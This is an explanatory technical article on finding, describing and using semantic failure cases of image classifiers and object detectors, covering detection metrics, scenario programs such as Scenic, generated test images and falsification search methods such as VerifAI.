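# Semantic failure cases in perception models: finding them, describing them, and using them for repair and safety assurance

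## What a semantic failure case is

A perception model is a learned model that uses sensor data, usually camera images, to label an image or to locate or outline the objects in it. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems rely on such models to find vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. A semantic failure case describes a group of a model's mistakes by properties that a person can name, such as the weather, the distance to a car or the car's colour. These properties are the semantic features of a scene, which is one arrangement of objects and conditions at one moment.

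In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019), Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that locates cars, on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one test situation, a car juts out across a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway, and the network gets about a third of the images wrong. An engineer could describe this failure as a pattern of pixels, as a single image or as a condition, and what the engineer can do next depends on which description they choose.

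Suppose the network detects the car in an image but misses it after someone changes the image's colour values by amounts too small to notice. The engineer now knows that the network is fragile around this image and can add the altered version to the training data, but has learned nothing about roads or cars. Attribution methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output, provide a little more information, but as Kim and colleagues observe, a person still has to judge what the highlighted pixels mean. A highlighted patch on a rear bumper could mean that the network responded to the car's colour, its shape or its nearness.

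A single misread image is easier to work with because an engineer can look at it, retrain on it and keep it as a test for the next version of the network. But the image shows a car of a particular model and colour, at a particular hour and distance, and the engineer cannot tell from one image which of these contributed to the error.

The condition Kim and colleagues extracted is that the network tends to fail when a car of one particular model is closer than 8.84 m on one stretch of that road. An engineer can use this condition to render hundreds more such scenes and count the failures, to look for real photographs that fit, or to keep the rest of the vehicle from relying on the network at close range. The condition is a general claim that may turn out false on new images, so somebody has to test it, whereas the failure on the original image has already been observed.

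### Scoring an object detector

An object detector outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a category such as "car", and a confidence score for every object it finds. Engineers evaluate the detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that a perfect detector would draw. People draw the ground-truth boxes by hand on photographs. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) avoids this work by using synthetic images, because a program that places a car in a picture already has the car's exact position and size.

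A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely they match by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Both research groups accept a detection when the IoU exceeds 0.5, so even a box of the right size fails if it sits a third of its width too far to the left. The two boxes then share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5.

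An accepted box is a true positive (TP). A box that matches no car, or a second box on a car that already has one, is a false positive (FP). A car without an accepted box is a false negative (FN). Engineers combine the three counts as follows:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the cars that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. *TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on detecting buttons and other widgets on computer screens, explains that F1 is preferable to a plain average because it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. Ordinary accuracy would require counting the places where the detector rightly drew nothing.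 *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) points out that this count is ambiguous because nobody labels the empty regions of an image.

Take an image with three cars in which the detector draws two boxes, both correct. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/5 = 0.8. Kim and colleagues label an image "correct" only if its F1 is greater than 0.8, so this one just fails. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues use a different test, under which an image counts as misclassified if precision or recall is below 0.75, and it fails there too. The two tests also agree on these variants:

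| Image | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars, two correct boxes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | incorrect |
| The same, plus a box on empty road | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | incorrect |
| One car with two boxes on it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | incorrect |
| Four cars, three correct boxes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | correct |

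So a detector can miss one car in four, possibly the nearest, and still pass. In an image with a single car, "incorrect" can mean a missed car, a badly placed box or an extra box. A rule that predicts incorrect detections therefore does not always predict missed cars.

Published comparisons of detectors mostly use a coarser figure, mean average precision. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, averaged over the object categories and usually also over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The standard benchmark is COCO, which has 80 object categories. SqueezeDet dates from 2016, and detectors have improved much since then. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first real-time detector to score above 60 out of 100 on COCO. They also find that recent detectors overfit to COCO and do worse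 on data that differ from it. An average over a whole benchmark cannot show where the remaining errors are. Standard reports also split the score by small, medium and large objects, which is about as close as standard scoring gets to a semantic description.

### Pixel changes and semantic changes

An adversarial example, in its usual form, is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a classifier $F$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a label in a chosen set $T$:

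$$\min_{\delta}\ \mu(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \in T$$

Here $\mu$ measures the size of the change. For a photograph of a stop sign, $T$ might contain only "yield sign", or every label except the one the model gave before. The fast gradient sign method quickly finds a workable $\delta$. For each pixel value, it computes whether an increase would raise the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It then shifts every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss, so the small effects add up.

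Dreossi, Jha and Seshia object that this search usually ignores what the model is for. Weather and traffic tend not to produce a finely tuned pattern across nearly two million colour values, but a car may well stand a little further to the left. They want the search to run over semantic modifications, meaning changes that could arise naturally in the application, such as moving a vehicle along or across the road or altering the brightness. They also object that misclassifications are not equally serious, since misreading a car far down the road may have no effect on the braking.

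Which changes are natural depends on the application, and engineers often know some of them in advance. Robinson and colleagues do not train their detector on upside-down images, a common way to enlarge a data set, because they reason that a person detector trained this way might mistake reflections in puddles for people when used in a self-driving car. This already describes a failure condition in words, although they did not search for it.

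Dreossi, Jha and Seshia consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying "with a security mind set", but ask that semantic changes come first. NIST, the US standards institute, still regards machine-learning systems as vulnerable to attack. Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), covers evasion attacks, which include altered inputs of this kind. Researchers also continue to propose defences for detectors, as in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists adversarial robustness as an open problem, alongside small and partly hidden objects.

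The disagreement is about who or what causes the failure. If an attacker can tamper with the image, the right thing to look for is the smallest harmful change, whatever its meaning. If the difficult inputs come from the road, a change that no road produces is little help in estimating how often the car will fail. The case for putting semantic changes first is strongest in the second setting, but it is a judgement about priorities. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia described their supporting experiments as preliminary.

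### The search as a formula

Kim and colleagues describe the semantic search in four parts, a form that also fits most later methods, even those that use other tools.

- $f = [f_1, \dots, f_n]$ is a list of feature values, such as rain, 18:00, a red bus, 12 m away. Each $f_i$ comes from a set $D_i$ of allowed values, and all the combinations together form the semantic feature space.
- $g$ is the scene generator, a simulator, renderer or generative model that turns $f$ into an image.
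- $h$ is the perception model.
- $e$ is the evaluation, which compares the model's output with the ground truth and returns "correct" or "incorrect", for instance by the F1 threshold above.

Running one test means computing $e(h(g(f)))$. The search is for a smaller set of values $d_i$ within each $D_i$ such that scenes drawn from the smaller sets are as likely as possible to fail:

$$\max_{d_1 \times \dots \times d_n}\ \Pr\big[\,e(h(g(f))) = \text{incorrect}\,\big]$$

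Because the region restricts each feature separately, it translates into a sentence such as "the distance is at most so much, and the model is one of these". Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a region that contains only one failing scene reaches a probability of 1. Methods therefore also have to require the region to be broad, and they differ in how they do so.

The frame also assumes that the features determine the image, which was not quite true in Kim and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Grand Theft Auto V placed pedestrians near the camera at random. No feature recorded them, and the detector often detected them as cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that this spoiled some of their results in one of their four test situations. In general, a failure looks like noise when its cause is missing from the feature list.

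Semantic features define a far smaller space than pixels do. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia therefore count $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ such images, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise. The generator of Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues has 14 features: one of 35 road backgrounds, up to three cars chosen from 36 car images, the position of each car along and across the road, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. Ten of these features vary continuously, so the count depends on how finely they are divided. With ten steps each, there are $35 \times 36^3 \times 10^{10}$ pictures with three cars, or about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$, a 17-digit number.

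Even that is too many to try, since a computer that rendered and tested a thousand pictures a second would need about half a million years. The smaller space makes the results readable and the search practical, but the search can still cover only part of the space, and the space leaves out any road outside the 35.

### Counterexamples, scenarios and error slices

A counterexample is a single input on which the model, or the system around it, violates its requirement. Under the test used by Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, one picture with a recall of 0.67 is a counterexample. Searching for counterexamples is called falsification.

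A scenario is a set or distribution of scenes, or of sequences of scenes over time, defined by stated conditions. For example, "A car juts out over the traffic island between 6:00 and 18:00, 5 to 20 m away" is a scenario whether the detector fails on all, some or none of its scenes. Kim and colleagues write their scenarios as short programs from which a computer can generate any number of scenes.

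An error slice is a group of inputs that share a nameable property and on which the model errs more often than it does overall. Establishing one therefore requires two error rates. In Kim and colleagues' traffic-island scenario, the detector failed on 34.7% of images from the whole scenario and on 87.2% of new images that met the 8.84 m rule. The term is most common where engineers sort existing photographs and have no image generator, but the comparison is the same in both settings.

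Showing that similar counterexamples form a slice requires knowing how often the model succeeds on inputs like them. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues examined 500 counterexamples and found one combination 13 times: a forest road, a white car seen from behind, and the other cars facing the camera. They summarized this as "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". This is a good example of a readable failure description, and it may be true, but the 13 failures do not establish it because the table they came from contains only failures. If the generator also produced hundreds of such images that the detector handled correctly, white cars on forest roads are not a particular weakness.

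Engineers want these descriptions for debugging, repair and assurance, and each use demands a higher standard of proof than the one before. In debugging, a description shows an engineer where to look, and a wrong one wastes an afternoon. Repair usually means retraining the model on more examples of the failing kind, so the description has to be exact enough to generate or collect them. For assurance, the description becomes evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It then needs a failure rate, and it has to hold on real roads as well as in a game. Assurance also needs conditions under which the model works, which Kim and colleagues extract by the same method. Falsification can't prove the absence of failures, because a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

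## Describing scenes by meaningful features

The scene generator largely determines which features an engineer can vary. Some generators take a fixed list of numbers. Others run a short program that describes a kind of scene. Still others use a generative model, a network trained on very many images, to produce a picture from a sentence or a photograph.

### Parameter vectors

Dreossi and colleagues call their 14-feature space a modification space. Each point is a vector of four identifiers, one for the background and one for each of the three car pictures, followed by the ten continuous values.

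The generator pastes cars onto a background and then adjusts the brightness and other picture settings. A pasted car looks wrong if it floats beside the road or is the wrong size. For each background, a person therefore draws a trapezoid around the stretch of road where cars may stand and specifies how large a car should be at the trapezoid's near and far edges. The generator interpolates between these two sizes. If a car is full size at the near edge and a fifth of that at the far edge, a car halfway along is three fifths of full size. The car's position and scale also determine its ground-truth box.

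A vector makes it possible to measure how different two scenes are. Dreossi and colleagues define the distance between scenes $m$ and $m'$ as

$$d(m, m') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[m_i \neq m'_i] + \lVert m_{5:14} - m'_{5:14} \rVert$$

The sum adds 1 for every identifier that differs, and the second term is the straight-line distance between the ten continuous values. One of the paper's example scenes has background 53 and a car at (0.50, 0.41). A second scene is the same except that this car is at (0.20, 0.80). The identifiers all match, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.39^2} \approx 0.49$. (The paper gives 0.48, presumably from unrounded coordinates.) A third scene keeps every position of the first but has background 13 and one different car model, so its distance from the first is exactly 2.

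These numbers depend on how the features are scaled. Swapping a forest road for an almost identical one adds 1, about twice as much as moving the car in the example. The scaling matters because Dreossi and colleagues required counterexamples in one experiment to be at least 0.5 apart, which would make the first two scenes near-duplicates.

The failure description that Dreossi and colleagues gave includes the words "white" and "forest", but none of the 14 numbers represents either one. The words come from implicit features, their term for notes that a person attaches to the pictures in the library. The generator cannot set a car's colour to white, but it can choose a picture with that note. How readable the result is therefore depends partly on how well somebody annotated the library.

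A collage can only show a car from the angles in its library, which here are front and rear. A 3D renderer can show it from any angle. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing platform built on the rendering program Blender. The user supplies 3D models of objects and a set of surroundings, then picks the features to adjust, called "controls". Some controls, such as the object's orientation, its surface texture or the camera's distance, change the scene before rendering, and others alter the finished image.

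Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It generally recognised an orange at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom against one brightly lit mountain background. Averages over zoom alone or background alone would have hidden this failure, so in practice it is useful to vary several features together.

### Scenario programs

Independent ranges work well for three cars on a marked stretch of road, but with twelve cars, uniform random placement produces cars that face sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language for specifying the relations between objects as well as their ranges. It is a probabilistic programming language, so a program makes random choices and every run yields a different scene. Kim and colleagues wrote their traffic-island scenario in Scenic.

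The following program, adapted from one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, describes a badly parked car:

```
1  from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
2  param weather = Uniform('CLEAR', 'RAIN')
3  ego = Car
4  place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
5  tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
6  parked = Car left of place by Range(0.25, 0.5),
7               facing tilt relative to roadDirection
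8  require (distance to parked) < 20
```

Line 1 loads the library for the simulator Grand Theft Auto V, which includes a map of roads and kerbs and a definition of a car. Line 2 makes clear weather and rain equally likely. Line 3 creates the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so by default the library places the car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic there. By default, the library also chooses one of 13 car models with equal probability, and a colour according to statistics on real cars.

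Line 4 picks a random point on the kerb visible to the camera and takes the road's direction there. Line 5 picks a random angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the left or right. Lines 6 and 7 place a second car 25 to 50 cm from the kerb and rotate it by that angle. Without `relative to roadDirection`, the angle would be measured from north, and on many streets the car would be parked across the road.

The gap runs from the kerb to the near side of the car, so the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on its model. Scenic calculates these values in the right order, so an engineer can add `with model BUS` without changing the rest of the description.

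Line 8 keeps only scenes in which the parked car is less than 20 m from the camera. In every program, Scenic also requires that objects stay inside the map, do not overlap and are visible from the camera car. To make a condition hold in at least 90% of scenes, an engineer can write `require[0.9]` instead of `require`.

Scenic produces scenes by rejection sampling. It runs the program, checks the resulting scene against the requirements, and if any of them fails, discards the scene and tries again. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program describes, restricted to scenes that meet the requirements. However, the sampler may discard many scenes before it accepts one. If one draw in 200 passes, a scene takes 200 attempts on average, and if no scene can pass, the sampler never stops. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most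 several hundred attempts, or a few seconds.

They reduce the waste by pruning, which removes places that cannot work before any sampling starts. If an object's centre is to lie in a region $R$ and the whole object has to fit inside a region $C$, the sampler can restrict the centre to

$$R \cap \mathrm{erode}(C, r)$$

where $r$ is the shortest distance from the object's centre to its edge, and "erode" shaves a strip of that width off the border of $C$. For a car 2 m wide on a road 7 m wide, $r$ is 1 m, so the centre has to lie in the middle 5 m and two sevenths of the draws become unnecessary.

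Another rule uses the direction of traffic. If a program specifies two cars that face opposite ways no more than 30 m apart, the sampler can skip every stretch of road with no oncoming traffic within 30 m. A third rule skips roads too narrow for the arrangement, except where another stretch of road nearby might hold part of it. None of the rules removes a valid scene, and together they could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. The sampler must analyse the program in advance to apply them, so in Scenic the layout of a scene cannot branch on a random value.

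An engineer can narrow a scenario written as a program by changing a line or two. Fremont and colleagues trained the SqueezeDet detector on 4,000 general road scenes and then tested it on two narrower scenarios. Its precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain, while its recall fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. So the detector still found nearly as many of the cars but drew more false boxes. Because time and weather changed together, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from darkness and how much from rain. A scenario with rain at noon would have helped to separate the two effects.

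### Movement and the third dimension

The programs above describe a single moment. In a longer paper, also titled *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviour over time. Each car or pedestrian can now have a behaviour, a function that picks an action, such as braking, at every time step. The simulator carries out the actions, advances by one step and returns the new positions. Behaviours can interrupt one another, so a car can follow its lane but brake whenever something comes within 5 m. Requirements can also cover a whole run, and Scenic discards the run if a `require always` condition ever fails or a `require eventually` condition never holds.

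The 2020 version also separates the driving scenario from the simulator. Fremont and colleagues ran one program unchanged in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. An engineer can therefore easily check whether a failure comes from the scenario or from one simulator's graphics.

Until 2023 Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box, and its test of whether one object could see another ignored anything standing between them. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the boxes with exact three-dimensional shapes and the visibility test with ray tracing, which follows lines of sight and notices what blocks them. One of their scenarios has a car crossing an intersection from behind buildings, and a single line states the difficult part:

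```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

This keeps only runs in which the crossing car stays hidden until it is less than 75 m away. The older version would have labelled the hidden car as visible, so a detector would have been marked wrong for missing a car that no camera could see. Vin and colleagues note that such errors had previously forced users to filter out bad images by hand. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, uses Scenic for scenarios in which parameters such as the test car's target speed and braking force are ranges.

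### Prompts, edited photographs and world models

A renderer can only show objects that have a 3D model, whereas a text-to-image model needs only a sentence. The prompt "a photo of a dog on a beach" sets two features, the animal and its surroundings. However, the model may generate a different kind of dog from those in the classifier's training data, and the test would then measure the effect of breed as well as the effect of the beach.

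Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, use a technique called Textual Inversion. They keep the image generator Stable Diffusion fixed and learn a new "word" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each word is a vector, adjusted over 3,000 steps so that prompts containing it reproduce the data set's own photographs of that category. A prompt then combines the learned word with a condition, such as "in the snow", "at night" or "with a person".

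Some of the resulting images lack the object or the condition. Vendrow and colleagues filter these out with CLIP, a vision-language model that computes embeddings for images and texts. They keep an image only if its embedding is close enough to the embeddings of two captions, one for the object and one for the condition. When the prompt included no condition, 92.6% of the images passed, compared with 80.3% for "in the grass" and 60.1% for "in the water".

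The filter may also remove valid but difficult images. Vendrow and colleagues set the threshold for the object so that a fifth of real ImageNet photographs would fail it. More than 92% of the generated images passed, which suggests that they look more typical of their category than real photographs do.

Editing a real photograph keeps more of the original scene. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) first uses a model to caption the photograph. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a painting instead of a photo, for example). Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as it was. In one example, the huskies pulling a sled become schnauzers, and the classifier no longer recognises a dog sled.

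Each edited image can be compared with its original. Prabhu and colleagues also passed the photographs through the generator without any edit, to check whether the redrawing itself caused errors. The accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 stayed at 79.9% on these unedited versions and fell to 74.0% on the edited images. This control is worth copying in any test with generated images.

An edit meant to change one attribute can also change others. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "people" to "athletes", the generator also changed the people's apparent race, and when they changed "woman" to "lifeguard", it also changed the person's apparent gender and build. Fifteen human raters gave the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism but 3.7 for carrying out the requested edit, with backgrounds lowest at 3.3.

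Both of these projects used the image generators of 2022 and 2023 and tested classifiers on single photographs. Driving companies have since built world models, which generate video of a drive under stated conditions. *GAIA-2* (2025), a paper from the British self-driving software developer Wayve, describes a world model that lets the user set the car's own speed and steering, the positions of other road users as three-dimensional boxes, the weather and time of day, and properties of the road such as the number of lanes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, announced the Waymo World Model in 2026. Waymo says users can control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene including other road users, and text for things like weather and time of day. These controls resemble the features of a scenario program, but a world model has learned to follow such instructions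 and may follow them imperfectly, whereas a simulator places a car exactly where the program puts it.

### Control, realism, labels and cost

| Feature space | Control | Realism | Label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter vector | exact, for the listed features | a collage or a 3D rendering | follows from the placement | picture library or 3D models |
| Scenario program | exact, including relations and movement | that of the simulator | follows from the geometry, if it accounts for hidden objects | maps, 3D models and a link to the simulator |
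| Prompt, edit or world model | broad but inexact | closest to camera images | probable, needs checking | computing time, discarded images, human checks |

The label column matters most for object detectors, because a prompt can specify that an image should contain a dog but not where the dog is, so someone still has to draw the boxes. World models that take boxes as input reduce this problem, provided that the video follows the boxes. Even for whole-image labels, the uncertainty can be as large as the effect under study. In the *LANCE* ratings of 50 images, the original label still fitted 95% of them. If the label no longer fits 5% of the whole set, those images could account for most of ResNet-50's fall of about six points.

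A simulator requires work before it produces the first image, but once the objects and maps exist, generating another thousand labelled scenes takes only computing time. Prompts need little preparation, and adding a condition takes only a new phrase, but every new batch of images needs filtering or checking. For a detector on a vehicle, a scenario program is usually the better place to start, because the failure description will refer to exact boxes and distances. Prompts and edits suit conditions that nobody has modelled, and they can help check whether a failure seen in a simulator also appears in more photographic images.

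### Choosing features, and failures that none of them describes

Someone has to choose which features to list. Dreossi and colleagues rely on knowledge of the application, and Leclerc and colleagues ask users to name the changes their model should withstand. In *LANCE*, much of the choice depends on the captions, which mention what is salient in a photograph. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may exclude changes that are hard to express in words.

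For a vehicle, the natural starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Fremont and colleagues suggest writing the ODD as one very general scenario and searching it for failures. For example, an ODD that permits motorways in daylight without snow becomes a restriction on the road region, a range for the time of day and a list of weather types. This restricts the search to conditions the developer has promised to handle. But an ODD specifies where a vehicle may drive, and a camera may be sensitive to things that no ODD includes, such as the pattern on a lorry's tarpaulin.

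If the cause of a failure is missing from the list of features, no description in the feature space can include it. Suppose a detector fails whenever a wet road reflects headlights, which happens in 30% of scenes, and the list contains neither reflections nor anything connected with them. Every region of the space then has a failure rate of about 30%, so no region stands out. The unrecorded pedestrians in Kim and colleagues' scenes may have had a similar effect.

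A feature missing from the description is even harder to notice when it never varies in the test scenes. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 recognised a rendered coffee mug less often when the camera could see inside it. They suspected that the cause was the mug's empty interior rather than the viewing angle itself, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually have coffee in them. To test this, they wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while adding water made "bucket" more likely. Testing this hypothesis took one author less than a day.

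In another case, leaving out whether a plate held food made grass look like the cause of a classifier's failures. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. When they used their learned word for ImageNet plates, accuracy was 75% on grass and 90% without it. The 2% result was so low because Stable Diffusion almost always draws empty plates, while the plates in ImageNet usually hold food. Accuracy on empty plates was 6%, and their photographs of a real plate, with and without food, on a table and on grass, confirmed the explanation. A plain "photo of a plate" from the same generator would have revealed the problem early, because those plates were empty too.

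Features can also be measured from the finished images. Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 surroundings and found that the classifier recognized it best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities. This is odd for a classifier thought to rely on context, since mugs are more common in kitchens than on mountains. They then measured how many edges each background contained and found that accuracy fell as the backgrounds became busier. They had not set busyness as a feature, but it explained the pattern better than the names of the places. Someone still has to suspect the right property before measuring it, and in the mug and plate cases the suspicion came from looking at the classifier's training images.

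## Searching for scenes that make the model fail

Once the features have names and ranges, testers must choose which combinations to render and test. The simplest methods choose scenes without looking at results. Others use the results so far to pick scenes where the model is more likely to fail. These methods usually find failures sooner, but the share of failures among their scenes no longer shows how often the model fails overall.

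### Sampling without feedback

Uniform random sampling draws every feature value independently, with equal probability across its range. It keeps nothing in memory and stops when the budget runs out. If failures fill a share $p$ of the space, the chance that $n$ scenes include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of scenes make the model fail, testing 300 randomly sampled scenes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one scene in a million does, reaching the same chance takes about three million scenes.

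Random points also cluster and leave gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence spreads its points more evenly, so that each box-shaped region's share of the points is close to its share of the volume. The Halton sequence is a common choice. The coordinates of its $n$-th point come from writing $n$ in base 2 for the first feature, base 3 for the second and so on through the prime numbers, then putting "0." in front of the reversed digits. For $n = 6$, the base-2 form 110 becomes 0.011, or 3/8, and the base-3 form 20 becomes 0.02, or 2/9.

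In Kim and colleagues' traffic-island scenario, the car is 5 to 20 m away and the time is between 6:00 and 18:00. The first six Halton scenes are:

| $n$ | Base 2 | Base 3 | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 12.5 m | 10:00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 8.8 m | 14:00 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 16.3 m | 7:20 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 6.9 m | 11:20 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 14.4 m | 15:20 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 10.6 m | 8:40 |

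After three scenes the distances divide the range into quarters, and the next ones fall into the gaps. An engineer can stop at any point and continue later by recording only $n$. The method works less well with many features. The ninth and tenth features use the primes 23 and 29, and both rise in equal steps over the first 22 scenes, so these scenes never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Shuffling the digits reduces this problem.

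### Sampling guided by earlier results

A guided search needs a score that measures how close each scene came to failing. For a detector, this could be the IoU of the best box on the nearest car. If the IoU falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the car comes closer, the search should try moving the car even closer. A score that only marked both scenes "correct" would not show which way to move the car.

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution $q_\theta$ over the features. In each round it draws a batch of scenes, ranks them by score and selects an elite $E_t$, for example the tenth that came closest to failing. It then chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the elite scenes most probable:

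$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{x \in E_t} \log q_\theta(x)$$

The solution is the mean and variance of the elite scenes for a normal distribution, and the frequency of each category among them for a categorical distribution. Suppose the four elite scenes have cars at 6, 8, 9 and 13 m, and three of them have rain. The next round draws distances from a normal distribution with a mean of 9 m and a standard deviation of 2.5 m, and gives rain a probability of 0.75.

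Engineers often blend the new parameters with the old ones to keep the distribution from narrowing too soon. For example, if the probability of rain was 0.5 and the new value is 0.75, putting 70% of the weight on the new value gives 0.675. The search ends after a set number of rounds or when the distribution hardly changes. A single normal distribution has one peak, so if the detector fails at both very short and very long distances, the search tends to settle on one of the two.

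Bayesian optimisation remembers every tested scene and its score. From these it fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scene, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. An acquisition function then weighs a bad predicted score against uncertainty. One common version tests the scene with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

With $\kappa = 2$ and a score that is negative when the model fails, a scene with a predicted score of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.02 gets 0.10 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.06, while one with 0.25 and 0.15 gets 0.25 − 2 × 0.15 = −0.05. The search tests the second scene, although its predicted score is higher, because its actual score could be much lower. The search usually stops when the budget runs out.

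Fitting the surrogate takes longer with every test, so the method suits slow simulators and a few continuous features. Engineers also use it to tune neural networks, and *Network architecture search of X-ray based scientific applications* (2024) calls it the state of the art for this.

Adaptive stress testing searches over sequences of events. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. At every time step the search chooses a disturbance $a_t$, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading, and receives a reward of $\log p(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state of the simulation. If the run ends without a failure, the search receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.

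The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the highest total reward goes to the most probable failure. A crash that requires one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 earns a higher reward than a crash that requires five with a probability of 0.1 each, since the second has a probability of only 0.00001. The search may store a tree of the sequences it has tried and their average rewards, or train a neural network to choose the disturbances. It stops when its budget runs out and returns the most probable failure it found, which may not be the most probable one overall. The ranking also depends on the probabilities that the engineer assumed.

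### How VerifAI joins sampler, simulator and monitor

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that runs such searches. The user defines the semantic feature space as a set of ranges or as a Scenic program. A sampler picks a point in this space, and VerifAI sends it to the simulator, which runs the scene with the system under test and returns the trajectory. A monitor then scores the trajectory against the requirement, which can be a formula about events over time. Active samplers, based on the cross-entropy method or Bayesian optimisation, use this score to choose the next point, while passive ones, such as uniform and Halton sampling, do not. VerifAI stores failing scenes in an error table, which can guide later sampling. It treats the simulator as a black box, so the same search works with different simulators.

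In one experiment, a simulated test car had to steer around a broken-down car behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the test car started to change lanes at 15 m. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the broken-down car's colour, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the network failed to detect the cones in front of an orange car, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the failure to the orange car behind the cones. An engineer could test this explanation by running the same scene with the broken-down car in other colours.

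### Searching over an object's pose

Guided search is not always worth the effort. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) compared it with random search over only six features, the three coordinates and three rotation angles of a single object. They rendered 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background and classified the images with Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Before the search, they tested each object from 36 common views. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of these images correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself was not the main cause of the later errors.

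They then drew positions and rotations uniformly at random. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses. The paper's headline figure of 97% errors comes from this test, but a camera on a car would hardly ever see most of these poses, such as a bus lying on its roof. A more worrying result for road use is that tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier recognised could make it fail.

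For the comparison, the search had to produce a particular wrong label, one of 50 for each object. The main renderer could not supply the slope of the classifier's loss $L$ directly, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated it for each pose parameter $w_i$ by rendering the object slightly to either side:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

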